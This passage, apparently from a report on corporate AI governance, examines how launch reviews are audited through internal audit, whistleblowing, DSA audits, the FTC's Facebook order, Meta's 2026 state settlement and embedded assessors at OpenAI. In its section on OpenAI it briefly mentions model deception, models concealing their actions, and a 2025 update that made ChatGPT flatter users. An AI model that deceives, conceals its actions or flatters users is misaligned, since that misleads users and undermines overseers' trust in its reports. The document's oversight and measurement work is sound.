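An internal auditor can test the review system by tracing launches back to their approvals and approvals forward to what was released. The auditor first picks 60 launches from the release software and looks for the decision that allowed each one, which can reveal launches that bypassed review. The auditor then picks 60 approvals and checks whether users received the approved version and whether anyone tested that the conditions of approval were met. Even if all 60 launches had a decision on record, by the rule of three up to 5 per cent of all launches could have gone out without one, or 500 a year at a company with 10,000 annual launches.

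The best-known procedure for auditing AI inside a company comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google. They borrowed from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, and divided an audit into five stages:

1. *Scoping*: the auditors compare the product's purpose with the company's principles and ask what harm it could do.
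2. *Mapping*: they identify the people who build the product and those it affects, and interview the builders.
3. *Artifact collection*: they gather the documents the team should have written, and record any that are missing.
4. *Testing*: they try to make the product fail and rank the risks they find.
5. *Reflection*: they compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the team.

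Large companies now do much of this in a launch review. The procedure examines one product before release, so it can't show whether the company's other reviews work. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Two of Raji's coauthors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team and no longer worked there 14 months after publication. Their dispute with Google concerned a research paper rather than an audit, but it is unlikely to have encouraged other employees to deliver bad news.

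Jonas Schuett, who had earlier applied the three lines of defence to AI, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) for auditors who are independent of senior management, report to the board and assess the whole risk management system. Schuett warned that managers could capture such a team, and that its usefulness would be limited by its members' ability to recognise bad practice.

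Meta's internal audit department plays this role for privacy. Meta's Privacy Red Team tests the company's controls more actively by posing as insiders or outsiders trying to get around them. A company could test launch review in the same way by submitting 40 invented launches with known faults. If reviewers caught 30 of them, the company could estimate its detection rate at roughly 75 per cent, which it can't do from its ordinary files. Reviewers would resent the test if managers used it to rank them, so the company should report results only for the whole group.

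### Whistleblowers

Auditors work from records, so they have trouble finding a problem that everyone agreed not to write down, but an employee who heard it discussed can report it. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about catastrophic risks and to send monthly updates to the person who reported the concern.

The number of reports an internal channel receives is a poor measure of its value, because employees who report nothing may have no concerns or may not trust the channel. Better measures are how often reports lead to changes and whether the employees who reported concerns are still at the company two years later. When internal channels fail, employees may take their concerns outside the company. Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta, testified against the company in a trial in August 2026.

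### Audits and certificates from outside

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 bars a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row and from charging a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report that says what it will change or justifies doing something else. The company must also publish the audit report, but it can remove confidential information.

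These audits check compliance with the law rather than individual launch decisions. The law requires companies to assess their risks "diligently", and auditors have to decide what that means. X left Grok out of three annual risk reports despite the audit requirement, which suggests that audits are weak protection when a company defines its product too narrowly.

Microsoft has also had nine AI products, including Copilot Health, certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To certify a product, an outside auditor checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. The certificate therefore gives some assurance that someone assessed Copilot Health's risks, but not that its answers about calf pain are safe.

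### The FTC's order against Facebook

The longest test of launch review imposed by a regulator began with Facebook's 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the privacy controls were effective from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users, whose number was later estimated at up to 87 million.

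In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and also covers Instagram and WhatsApp. Its main requirements are these:

- Facebook must review every new or changed product, service or practice for privacy before release and document its decisions.
- An independent assessor, whom the FTC must approve, examines the programme every two years. The assessor has to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say.
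- A board committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and the assessor reports to it every quarter. Only a supermajority of the board can remove its members, so Mark Zuckerberg can't do it alone.
- Compliance officers, whom only that committee can remove, run the programme. They and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company complies, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties.
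- If an incident exposes the data of 500 or more users, the company must document it and inform the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

The assessor soon found problems, and in May 2023 the FTC alleged, partly on the basis of the assessor's work, that the privacy programme had several gaps and weaknesses that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC also accused the company of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, where children could join group chats with people their parents had not approved. It said some outside apps had kept access to users' data long after Facebook promised to cut them off. The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied, which would have let an outside assessor block every launch.

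Meta called the FTC's proposal to change the 2020 order a political stunt and went to court, where a judge declined in November 2023 to stop the commission. The FTC does not appear to have imposed the changes since, so the original order seems to still apply. Meta says its board committee, now called the Audit & Privacy Committee, still receives a briefing on the independent assessment at least quarterly. The committee has other duties, which may leave it less time for privacy.

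The order has changed how Meta works, since the company built its review programme largely to comply. The 2023 allegations also show that an assessor who tests evidence can find weaknesses that managers' assurances would have hidden. But the order covers only personal data, so a chatbot that flirts with a child might not violate it if the company handled the child's data properly. Where personal data is involved, the assessor is well placed to examine Meta's own audits of automated decisions, because that work requires access to the launch files.

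### Meta's 2026 settlement with the states

Meta came under another outside auditor in August 2026, when it settled claims that it had harmed children through Instagram and Facebook. The settlement came eight days into a trial in Oakland, California. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that 52 attorneys general joined the deal, which is worth up to $17.1 billion. About $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta denied the allegations. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal the same day, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. Privilege could matter to any outside auditor, because lawyers take part in many launch reviews and a company may try to withhold their advice.

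The auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to Fortune (2026). Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices jointly choose the auditor. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor can see raw data and internal communications, question staff, and take concerns directly to the states. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

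The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed independent verification but said the public is unlikely to see the data. Confidentiality may make Meta's staff more candid with the auditor, but it also means parents and researchers will have to trust six government offices to notice a weak audit.

Some of the settlement's terms are precise enough to measure. The California Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), says Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. This is a useful target, but Meta could meet it by answering the easy reports first. If teenagers filed 100,000 reports a week, Meta could miss the deadline on 10,000 of them, including the most serious, and still meet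 the target. The auditor should look at response times by severity, and check whether a "response" removed the content or only acknowledged the report.

The settlement adds little oversight of AI products. The terms the attorney general's office lists concern social media features, such as a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, and none is specifically about chatbots. A time limit on Instagram might also limit conversations with an AI character inside the app, but these terms don't require anyone to test what the character says. The states are aware of the gap. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) quotes Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, as saying that chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

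### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has agreements with four outside organisations whose assessors work inside the company, although no court ordered it to let them in. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people, and METR for measuring how well models complete long tasks on their own. Transluce builds tools for studying models' behaviour, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

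Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Even a short delay matters for a product that changes every few months, because users may have moved to a new model by the time they can read about the old one. The effect of redactions is harder for outsiders to judge, so an assessor could help by stating whether the published evidence is enough to support the conclusion.

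The main limitation for consumer products is scope. A finding that a model conceals its actions matters to ChatGPT's users if ChatGPT runs on that model. But many consumer harms depend on what OpenAI adds to the model, such as memory, age checks and complaint handling, and the four organisations specialise in other areas. An embedded assessor could have noticed the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users only if the agreement covered routine changes in tone as well as dangerous capabilities. Adding a clinician or a child-safety organisation to the group would extend its coverage to the harms ordinary users are most likely to face.

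### Is internal review mainly for show?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethics work that improves a company's reputation more than its products. Some evidence supports the charge. Meta's approved standards allowed romantic chats with children, companies have closed or broken up teams that raised objections, and the published figures measure effort rather than results. A company also benefits from a review that approves everything, because it can cite the approval in court.

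There is good evidence against the strong version of the charge, that review changes nothing. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had turned down a project to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about bias. When Microsoft announced its revised Responsible AI Standard in 2022, it also said it would retire software that claimed to infer emotions from faces. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case, because the company gave up a planned release of a main product. Google and Microsoft gave up much less, and we would expect such small refusals even from a review that rarely stops anything important.

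Both sides rely on selected cases that companies publicise or lawsuits uncover. Even when a company reports an improvement, it can be hard to tell whether the review led to it. For example, Copilot Cowork, which went through Microsoft's Sensitive Use review, refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. The reviewers may have insisted on this, or the product team may have planned it from the beginning.

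Reviews probably change products, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much, or whether reviews prevent the worst harms. A company could find out with two kinds of study.

The cheaper check is for the company to keep a copy of each product as the team first submitted it, then run the same hidden tests on that copy and on the released version. Suppose the first version of a chatbot stores an unapproved health note in 12 of 1,000 test conversations and the released version does so in one. The difference is an estimate of what changed during the review. It could overstate the review's effect, because the team may have made some of the repairs without being asked. It could also understate the effect, because it misses faults that teams avoided because they expected a review.

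A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. The company takes launches of moderate risk, gives a random half a deep review and the other half the usual light one, and counts the harmful incidents over the following year. The number of launches needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

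Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of launches that cause an incident after light and deep review. Detecting a drop from 4 to 2 per cent would take about 1,140 launches in each group. A company with 30,000 light reviews a year has enough launches, but the deep reviews would take 45,600 hours at 40 hours each, or about 30 people for a year. The trial should exclude high-risk launches, because deliberately giving them a light review would be indefensible. It therefore couldn't measure how well review works for those launches.

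Both groups also need the same monitoring. Reviewers often ask for extra detectors as a condition of launch, and a product with more detectors will appear to have more incidents. The people who classify the incidents shouldn't know which review a product received. An outside auditor should have a copy of the plan from the start, so that the company can't change its definition of an incident after seeing the results.
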